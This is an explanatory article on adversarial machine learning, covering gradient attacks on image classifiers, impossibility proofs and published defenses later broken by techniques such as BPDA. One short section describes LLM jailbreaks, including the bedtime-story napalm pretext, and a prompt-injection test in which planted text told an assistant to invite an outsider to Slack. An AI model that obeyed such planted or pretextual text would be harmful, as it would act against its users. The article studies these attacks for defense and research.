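# Choosing which AI vulnerabilities to study when no general defense is in sight

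## What a vulnerability is in machine learning, and why researchers have to choose

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies attacks on systems that learn from data, and ways to build systems that withstand them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes these attacks as exploiting the statistical nature of such systems. The ability to withstand attacks is called robustness.

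In ordinary software, a vulnerability is usually a mistake that a programmer can find in the code and correct. A trained model has no faulty line of code to correct, because its behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusted until the model did well on a large set of examples. Such a model can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail on an adversarial example, which is an input that somebody chose to make it fail. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer this broad definition to narrower ones that require a barely visible change to a picture.

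Researchers have looked for a general defense for more than a decade without finding one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that even the field's "toy" problems remained largely unsolved. Researchers therefore have to choose which failures to study and what sort of result to aim for, and they have published conflicting answers.

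### The cat and the guacamole

The standard illustration is a photograph of a tabby cat, which Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* uses to attack Inception v3, a Google image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The picture measures 299 by 299 pixels with three color values each, or 268,203 numbers. Athalye arbitrarily picked "guacamole" as the wrong answer to aim for and limited the change in each color value to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

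The attack borrows its mathematics from training. During training, a program works out in which direction a small change to each weight would reduce the model's error, and moves all the weights slightly that way. This is gradient descent. The attacker leaves the weights alone and does the same calculation for the pixels, this time to make "guacamole" more probable. Let x be the original picture, x̂ the altered one, α the size of a step and ε the largest permitted change. Each round then consists of two operations:

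x̂ ← x̂ + α · ∇ log P(guacamole | x̂)

x̂ ← clip(x̂, x − ε, x + ε)

The first step moves every color value in the direction that raises the probability of "guacamole" (∇ stands for that direction). The second step pulls back any value that has passed the limit. The model's probability for "guacamole" was about 1.5 percent after 10 rounds, about 56 percent after 20, and about 99 percent after 100. A person sees the same cat in both pictures.

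In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a picture of a cat altered so that a classifier labels it "guacamole". He says this is not a real threat, since nobody is going to try to pass cats off as guacamole, but he sees it as a sign of something fundamental about how these models behave. The attack is fairly fragile, as a slight rotation restores the label "tabby cat", according to labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), a post by Athalye's research group. The group then changed its method to search for alterations that survive rotation, blur and zoom, and used it to 3D-print a turtle that the same classifier labels "rifle" from every viewpoint.

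### Two discoveries in 2013

Earlier researchers had evaded spam filters and other simple classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) gave a general evasion method based on gradients and tested it on programs that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones. These detectors counted how often each of roughly 100 keywords occurred in a file. Content is easy to add to a malicious PDF but hard to remove without corrupting the file, so the attack only added keywords. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past the linear detector, which multiplied each keyword count by a fixed weight and added up the results. An attacker without a copy of the detector could plan the attack nearly as well using a stand-in trained on 100 files that the real detector had labeled.

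Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They studied deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition. For every network and picture they tried, they could find a nearly invisible change to the picture that produced a wrong label.

Their more surprising result was that attacks transfer, meaning that an attack made for one model can also fool another. They split a set of 60,000 handwritten digits in half and trained a separate network on each half. Then they altered test digits to fool the first network and showed them to the second, which had the same design. At the smallest distortion that fooled the first network, the second got 5.9 percent wrong, compared with 2.4 percent under random noise of similar strength. When they increased the distortion by more than 50 percent,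 the second network's error rate rose to 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent under random noise of that strength. The two networks had no training images in common, so their shared failures were not an accident of one network's training.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Language models brought new kinds of adversarial example. One is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a well-known case, the user asks for a napalm recipe on the pretext that their mother used to read it aloud at bedtime.

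Prompt injection works against the user. A third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. In a test from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), an AI assistant read planted text saying that company policy required it to invite an outsider to a Slack workspace before continuing with the user's request.

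### Threat models and robust accuracy

No system is robust against an attacker who can do anything, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can say what would count as breaking the defense. In the cat example, the attacker wants the label "guacamole", knows everything about the model and may change each color value by up to 2.

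In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights and code. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Evaluators usually grant the attacker white-box access even when a real one would lack it, following the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. They also ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they are meant to break, because an attack that worked on an earlier defense can fail on a new one for trivial reasons. For instance, the new defense may scramble the gradients that the attack follows without removing the model's errors.

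For image classifiers the usual measure is robust accuracy. It is the share of test inputs x for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ.

Here f is the classifier, a function that takes a picture and returns a label. The picture x is a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. δ is a list of changes, one for each number in x, and Δ is the set of all δ that the threat model permits. In the most studied version, Δ contains every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest single change in δ. Other versions limit ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, so one pixel can change a lot if the others barely change. These measures of size are called ℓp norms, and robustness to changes no larger than a fixed ε is called small-perturbation robustness.

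A picture counts toward robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under every permitted change. Leaving the picture unchanged is also permitted, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

Researchers have not agreed on a Δ, the set of changes an attacker may make to an input, for language models. Rando and colleagues point out that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, so it makes sense to keep the attacker close to the original picture. But a language model that should never give bomb-making instructions should refuse however the request is worded, and there is no original input to stay close to. "Harmful" has no formal definition either. Evaluators mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reached its goal, and often use another language model to judge whether it did.

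### Why failed attacks prove little

A claim of robustness covers every δ in Δ, so a single δ that fools the model refutes the claim for that picture, however many others failed. Failed attempts prove robustness only if they cover all of Δ, which is enormous. In the cat picture, each of the 268,203 color values can take up to five settings, so the number of permitted pictures can have more than 187,000 digits.

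Random testing cannot replace deliberately attacking a system. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

So in practice a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 pictures right and an attack then fools it on 400 of those. Its robust accuracy is at most 50 percent, and a better attack could lower that figure. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, reports only upper bounds, because computing the exact value is generally intractable. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no δ in Δ changes the label of a given picture. Certified lower bounds are often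 far below the true value, and each proof covers only the pictures it was carried out for.

A failed attack is evidence that a defense works, but its weight depends on how hard and how cleverly somebody tried to break the defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they took from leading conferences, although almost all had survived adaptive attacks by their own inventors. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses for language models. Earlier tests of most of these had found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

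The asymmetry has a limit. If a defense is claimed to be robust only to changes with ‖δ‖₂ up to 1.5, an attack that uses a larger change does not disprove the claim, though it may well show that the claim is of little use.

### Exploits, mechanisms and milestones

The PDF detector is a simple example of what researchers choose between. A single doctored file that gets past it is an exploit, and so is the recipe "add these ten keywords". A linear detector gives each keyword the same weight in every file, so the attack was always to add the keyword that counted most in the file's favor until its count reached the cap, then move on to the next. The first was usually /Linearized. This keyword and several others occur mainly in legitimate files, but anyone can insert them into a malicious one. The failure mechanism, which is the cause shared by a whole family of exploits, is that the detector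 treated these easily added keywords as evidence that a file was legitimate. The attack is also interpretable, because a person can describe it and carry it out by hand. The attack on the cat picture is not interpretable, because nobody can say in words which pixels to change.

A researcher could also set a smaller target without addressing the cause, such as a detector that still catches 90 percent of malicious files after an attacker adds up to ten keywords. This would be an intermediate milestone, a limited goal that people pursue because reaching it should help with a larger one.

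Finding and patching exploits is the quickest of these kinds of work, and it helps immediately. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter whose designers noticed that spammers were misspelling telltale words and built the filter to withstand that specific tactic. It still made mistakes in the worst case, and years later no perfect spam filter existed, but it dealt with what spammers were doing at the time. However, the work does not end, because attackers move to the next exploit, and what the defender learned from the last one may be of little help.

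Research on mechanisms is slower, and it may produce no usable explanation. Szegedy and colleagues admitted in 2013 that they lacked a deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur, and twelve years later Rando and colleagues wrote that the field was still struggling to explain why they exist. An explanation can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, and because attacks can transfer between models, there is some reason to expect it to apply to more than one. It can also suggest a remedy, though not necessarily a practical one. Biggio and colleagues proposed detectors that pass a file only if it closely resembles known legitimate files, which would probably cause more false alarms.

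A milestone makes progress measurable because everyone works on the same problem and a single good attack can disprove a false claim. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models should break its large, vague goal into sub-problems of this sort. But researchers risk spending years on a solution that fits only the small problem. Small-perturbation robustness, the best-known milestone, began as a toy problem whose inventors hoped its solution would carry over to others.

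### Protecting systems and understanding models

How these drawbacks and benefits compare depends partly on the reason for the research. One reason is to protect systems people already use. Another is to find out how models work and where they differ from human judgment.

Someone with the first aim has to start from what attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and must evade software that recognizes the broadcast. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers do not mind the obvious changes. In 2018 the researchers could not find a real case in which an attacker needed a change that no human could detect. On this view the cat example is nearly irrelevant, and a patch against cropping is worth having even if researchers learn nothing about neural networks from it.

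For someone with the second aim, the cat is the more useful example to study because the model classifies it as guacamole after a change that people don't notice. Carlini and colleagues note that small changes can reduce a classifier's accuracy from better than human to the level of random guessing, which suggests that it reaches its decisions in a fundamentally different way from a person. They also consider worst-case attacks useful where no attacker exists, such as in testing a self-driving car's vision system, because a system that a determined adversary cannot make fail is unlikely to fail by chance.

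Work toward one aim can serve the other. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, added a note to their paper defending work on tiny perturbations as basic research that may later matter for security. But the two aims can also conflict. When a company patches its language model against a newly reported jailbreak, its users are immediately safer. As Rando and colleagues observe, though, the patch makes it harder for researchers to tell whether models are becoming more robust, because the model has changed and the company often does not say how.

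## What the impossibility proofs show about general defenses

A decade of failed defenses suggests that a general defense is hard to build, but it does not prove that one is impossible. Several groups have tried to prove impossibility, but their theorems hold only under assumptions about the data, the model or the attacker. The proofs about images do not rule out a general defense for real image classifiers, and those about language models mostly rule out particular designs, such as a filter outside the model.

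### Errors that are rare but close to everything

The geometric proofs rest on concentration of measure. In a space with many dimensions, a region that holds even a small fixed share of the space can lie close to almost every point in it. A picture in CIFAR-10, a common test set of small color photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, so it corresponds to a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The points that a classifier gets wrong form a region in that space.

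Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the idea to random noise. Take a correctly classified picture and add to each of its n numbers a separate random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the classifier gets a share μ of these noisy pictures wrong, where μ is less than half. By a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality,

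median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Distance here means ‖δ‖₂, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. When the error rate μ is 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so at least half of all noisy pictures lie within 2.33σ of an error. The noise is about σ√n long, or 55σ in 3,072 dimensions. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy picture is 5.54 away from the original but at most about 0.23 from an error.

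The mismatch is easiest to explain when the errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points directly toward the boundary can move a picture across it, and that part is a single number with standard deviation σ. It exceeds 2.33σ one time in a hundred, so an error rate of 1% means the boundary is 2.33σ from the original picture. The rest of the noise is spread over the other 3,071 directions, where it adds length without bringing the picture closer to an error. An attacker instead puts the whole change into the direction of the boundary. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender, since no other error region of the same probability gives a larger median distance.

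The theorem holds for any classifier, however it works. The limit on this distance rises only if the classifier makes fewer errors, and doubling it to 4.65σ requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. The bound applies only to the noisy pictures, not to the clean one they came from. But when Ford and colleagues measured several real classifiers, the errors near clean pictures were also at roughly the distance that a flat boundary would predict.

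*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves a similar bound for the artificial task of telling apart points on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. If a model labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. For 99 percent accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues also trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A gradient search still found errors, on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

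Similar bounds hold for data other than spheres and bell curves. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a proof that, for random strings of n bits, an attacker can raise the error rate from 1 percent to 50 percent by flipping on the order of √n bits.

All these bounds apply only when the error rate is above zero, and on the spheres a classifier can reach zero. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, with a form suited to the task, on an unlimited supply of points. It learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) described a method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data.

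### Whether real pictures meet the assumptions

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to pictures in general. They scale every color value to lie between 0 and 1, so that all possible pictures fill a cube with n dimensions. Pick any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. A random picture from that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

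1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube, so it measures how tightly the class bunches together. If the pictures spread evenly, U equals 1. Such pictures would look like television static, and for them the probability at ε = 1 is above 99.9 percent. A change of length 1 is small, because the diagonal of the cube for CIFAR-10 is 55.

Unlike in static, neighboring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so the pictures of a class occupy a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous. If a class were spread evenly over half the range of each color value, U would be 2 to the power 3,072, and the bound would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, equivalent to changing every color value by a third of its full range. The bound is also weak when the threat model limits the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞, which is the most studied case. Shafahi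 and colleagues concluded that the question in their title was "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. They still suspected that the limits for complex pictures were far worse than people expect.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the pictures to fit in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. If some classifier withstands nearly all changes up to size ε, then at least one class must have nearly all its pictures in a small part of the space that the classifier assigns to it, making up at most exp(−nε) of that space. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10⁻¹³³. This concentration does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place, but one does exist if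 each class has its own small region and the regions are more than 2ε apart. The earlier theorems remain true for data that are spread out more evenly. The proof gives no general method for finding the robust classifier, so it does not provide a defense that anyone could install.

The available measurements suggest that current classifiers are less robust than geometry allows. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1 percent of the digits and whose average distance from them was 6.59. A network they trained had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7 percent, but its errors lay only 1.3 away. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the effect of geometry from samples of real data sets and found that it could not be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

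More recent theory has done little to change this. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) applies geometric inequalities to image networks with random weights, which differ from trained ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

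### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Even where a robust classifier exists, it might have to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case in which this is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of features:

- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Let p be 0.95.
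- Each of the d other features comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is a small number.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature points to the right label only 51 percent of the time. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature toward the wrong label. This reverses the sign of the average, so a classifier that uses only the average is wrong about 99.9 percent of the time. The same change is far too small to turn x₁ from +1 into −1.

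The theorem covers every possible classifier for these data. If ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ (δ is now an error rate, not a change to a picture), then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99 percent ordinary accuracy has at most 19 percent robust accuracy. At 96 percent ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76 percent.

The feature x₁ is misleading in 5 percent of examples. A classifier that errs on 1 percent of all examples can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must follow the weak features instead of x₁ on at least four-fifths of them. The attack makes the other 95 percent of examples look exactly like misleading examples of the opposite class, so following the weak features now gives the wrong answer. The classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95 percent, or 19 percent.

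A classifier that uses only x₁ gets 95 percent with or without the attack, so in this model robustness lowers accuracy by about five points. The conflict would disappear if p were 1, so whether real pictures involve the same trade-off depends on whether they contain a reliable feature that is always right. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) combined a theorem with measurements on image benchmarks and concluded that the trade-off there is "not intrinsic", although the measurements cover particular sets of pictures and do not guarantee perfect results on new ones. Tsipras and colleagues found that training against attacks lowered ordinary accuracy on the full training sets, but such a drop could come from the training method as well as from the data.

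### The argument from human vision

People can still recognize a cat in a picture after changes that make a classifier misidentify it. Pal and colleagues take this as evidence that natural pictures can be classified both accurately and robustly. If they are right, no correct theorem can rule out a classifier that does both on natural pictures.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 model, allowing each color value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The model kept 74 percent accuracy. In a small study, they then showed people pictures that had fooled the model, and estimated from the answers that people would label about 90 percent of all the attacked pictures correctly. The remaining 10 percent no longer fit their original labels. One attack had altered a horse so much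 that people disagreed with the label "horse".

Perfect robust accuracy is the wrong target on this benchmark because a classifier could reach it only by giving answers that people reject. The model still scored 16 points below people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

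The 90 percent figure for humans may also be too high. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain, so the researchers designed their attack against a network and tested whether it also fooled people. A white-box attack on human vision might succeed much more often, so 90 percent is an upper bound on human robustness, just as a measured robust accuracy is for a classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite experiments in which small changes, computed on networks trained to be robust, misled people looking at high-resolution pictures. Human vision is good evidence that classifiers can become much more robust, but weaker evidence that anything can withstand every small change.

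### The difficulty of checking a network

Anyone who built a robust network would still need to confirm that it was robust, which is hard in general. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a given range is NP-complete for networks made of ReLUs. These very common units compute max(0, x), so negative inputs become 0 and positive ones stay the same.

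The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In each puzzle, one must choose true or false for a set of statements so that a list of conditions holds, each of the form "at least one of these three is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test a condition:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Joining such units gives a network that reaches a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly check every network could then quickly solve every such puzzle, along with thousands of other problems that computer scientists generally believe have no fast solution.

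NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be easier. Katz and colleagues tested their checking program on 45 networks from a prototype system that keeps drones from colliding. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and since a ReLU is either on or off, a naive check would have to cover up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The program could ignore most of them. For a handful of inputs to one of the networks, it either proved that no change up to a given size altered the network's advice or found a change that did. Each check took from about a second to four hours. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition. But the drone networks were tiny by present standards, and Katz and colleagues could prove robustness for all inputs only on small networks.

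Computational hardness also affects attackers, because finding the misclassified image closest to a given picture is NP-hard in general. It hinders them less than defenders, since they can use any misclassified image within the allowed distance, and a gradient search often finds one.

### Filters around language models

The geometric bounds do not apply directly to language models, which have no agreed set of permitted input changes. Several proofs from 2025 and 2026 instead cover defenses that companies add to a model.

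*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that reads each prompt and blocks the harmful ones. The filter must run much faster than the model, since otherwise its owner could use the filter in the model's place. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A model with enough computing power can recover a harmful request hidden this way, but the faster, weaker filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem states that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

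The first theorem proves only that there exists a model for which its result holds. Ball and colleagues construct one that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. They admit that this behavior may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, for example, an attacker used a flaw once regarded as theoretical to steal over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a fair reason for caution, but it does not show that any deployed model behaves this way. A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, including filters more powerful than the model. It applies where judging whether an answer is harmful is very hard, as it might be for a complicated business plan, and has little bearing on a plain recipe for a bomb. Neither theorem covers defenses that use the model's weights or change its training.

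Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, examine a program D that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. Let f(x) be a score for how harmful the result of prompt x is, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. One would like D to have three properties:

- Similar prompts get similar rewrites, so D is continuous.
- Safe prompts stay as they are: D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
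- Every rewritten prompt is safe: f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

No D can have all three properties if f is continuous and the space of prompts is connected and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. Under these conditions, some sequence of safe prompts gets ever closer to a prompt that scores exactly τ, which is not safe. D leaves every prompt in the sequence unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the unsafe prompt unchanged.

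Software has checked the proof, but the result is limited. The basic theorem guarantees only that a borderline prompt gets through. To show that clearly unsafe prompts get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that the harm score rises steeply enough near the threshold. A filter that refuses some prompts is not continuous, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also does not cover safety training or filters on the model's output.

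*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) addresses prompt injection in models closer to the systems people use. A language model turns both its user's instructions and the web page it is reading into the same kind of internal numbers, and in many designs nothing forces the model to keep the two apart. The paper proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in any model of this sort. The proof does not cover designs that enforce the separation. It also does not rule out imperfect defenses, including one that stops all but one attack in a million.

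## Image-classifier defenses that were published and then broken

No proof ruled out a robust image classifier, so researchers kept proposing defenses in hundreds of papers. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later attacks showed to be ineffective. Most were broken in batches of about ten.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 several groups had stopped trying to label altered pictures correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined the first seven papers of this kind, which proposed ten detectors in total, and considered three attackers. The first does not know there is a detector, and the second knows everything about it. The third knows how the designers trained the detector but has no copy of it, so must practice on a substitute.

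Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the unaware attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One detector was a digit classifier with an eleventh label, "adversarial", which its designers had trained on altered digits. It caught 98.5 percent of the pictures altered by an attacker who did not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the retrained network, and it succeeded every time. The average size of the change, ‖δ‖₂, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On the color photographs of CIFAR-10, this detector and a similar one did poorly even against the unaware attacker, because catching 70 percent of altered pictures meant rejecting 40 percent of ordinary ones.

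The detectors' designers had mistaken features of existing attacks for properties of all adversarial examples. But Carlini and Wagner had to work out a separate attack objective for each detector, and an obvious choice often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

### How a defense can hide its gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine defenses left the model's errors in place but kept its gradients from leading an attack to them. Athalye and colleagues call this fault obfuscated gradients. After correcting for it, they defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

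Suppose a defense rounds every color value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees the picture. Call the rounding step g, and let s be the score that the classifier gives to the wrong label. The attack on the cat picture worked by following the slope of this score. For a single color value x, the slope is now

slope of s(g(x)) = s′(g(x)) · g′(x)

g is a step function. Its slope g′(x) is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps, so the product is zero and the attack never changes the input. An evaluator who sees only the final number concludes that the defense works.

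However, the defense has not removed the errors. A value of 0.44 rounds to 0.4, but adding 0.02 makes it 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change each color value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If the values are evenly spread, the attacker could push 62 percent of them across a rounding boundary. Each of these would then change by 0.1 in the classifier's input, more than three times the limit.

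The attacker can get around this because g(x) is always close to x, so the staircase rises at an average slope of 1. The attacker passes the picture through the real rounding step to compute the classifier's output, but uses 1 in place of g′(x) to compute the direction of the next change. Each direction is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more rounds, but it still finds the errors. Athalye and colleagues named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. When they also left out the real rounding step in computing the classifier's output, the attack became much weaker or failed.

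Randomness can hide a gradient too. One ICLR defense resized each picture to a random size and padded it with a random border. A change that fools the classifier after one draw may then fail after the next. The inventors dismissed an attack over a large range of draws as "computationally impossible". But the attacker needs only a sample. If t is a random transformation and E stands for the average over all draws, then

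∇ E[s(t(x))] = E[∇ s(t(x))]

so averaging the gradients from a number of draws gives an estimate of the right direction. The same method had produced the 3D-printed turtle. It reduced this defense's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. Against another defense, which randomly switched off parts of the network, ten draws per round were enough.

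In the remaining cases the defense involved a very long computation. PixelDefend, for instance, used a second network to "purify" a picture step by step before classification. The gradient has to pass back through every stage, and if each of fifty stages halved it, it would shrink by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Here too the attackers could use BPDA, since a purified picture looks much like the original. Accuracy fell from 46 percent to 9 percent.

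Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms by which a defense's own inventors could notice the problem:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- A larger permitted change does not make the attack more successful.
- An attacker with no limit at all still fails on some pictures.

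None of these symptoms should appear if the white-box attack is working properly. The first, for example, suggests that the longer search is getting stuck. One of the seven defenses, thermometer encoding, replaced each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. The paper that introduced it reported 80 percent accuracy under its own white-box attack, but only 67 percent on pictures made to fool a different model.

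"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" showed that one mechanism had made seven quite different defenses look strong. This diagnosis was more useful than seven separate exploits, and it came with techniques that later attackers could reuse. But it explains why the tests failed, not why the classifiers make errors in the first place. Avoiding obfuscated gradients therefore lets a designer measure a defense's robustness more reliably but does not increase it.

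The other two defenses kept their claimed accuracy. Both used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks made against it. The better one still got 47 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures right at the usual limit, and its inventors had checked for all the symptoms on the list. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy to only 30 percent, probably because the combined model had trained against a weak attack and never learned to withstand a strong one.

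### Thirteen more

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Almost no researchers who proposed defenses in 2017 had designed attacks against them, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still needed no new techniques. The inventors of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not answer the first message.

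The table gives examples from both rounds, with figures from Athalye and colleagues and from Tramèr and colleagues. The limit is about 0.031 per color value unless the table lists a different one.

| Defense | Broken in | Accuracy under the inventors' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
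| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity (limit 0.01) | 2020 | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 2020 | 57% | 44% |

Mixup inference, which blended each picture with other pictures before classifying it, kept more of its accuracy than the other defenses in the table because of adversarial training. The adversarially trained model it used already reached 42.5 percent accuracy without any blending.

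Obfuscated gradients were again a common cause of failure, but not the only one. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity, a defense that combined several deliberately different networks, stopped its attacks after ten rounds. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the size of each step, which lowered accuracy from 48 percent to 26 percent. Increasing the number of rounds to 250 then lowered it to 10 percent, and making three attempts per picture lowered it to 7 percent. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and works back toward the original, fooled the defense on the remaining pictures.

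Another of the thirteen defenses repeated the error of 2017. It flagged a picture if adding random noise changed the classifier's scores by an unusual amount, and its inventors claimed a detection rate of 71 percent. Standard attacks produce pictures that the classifier labels with either very low or excessively high confidence, and the test could detect both. Tramèr and colleagues made pictures whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. With one adjustment for the noise, they reduced the detection rate to zero.

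### Why warnings about the flaw did not prevent it

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, an essay published with the 2020 results, Carlini (2020) wrote that he was most worried by the fact that inventors now knew about the flaw. Their papers argued at length that the defense did more than disrupt the attacker's search, but he reported that in every such case it only disrupted the search.

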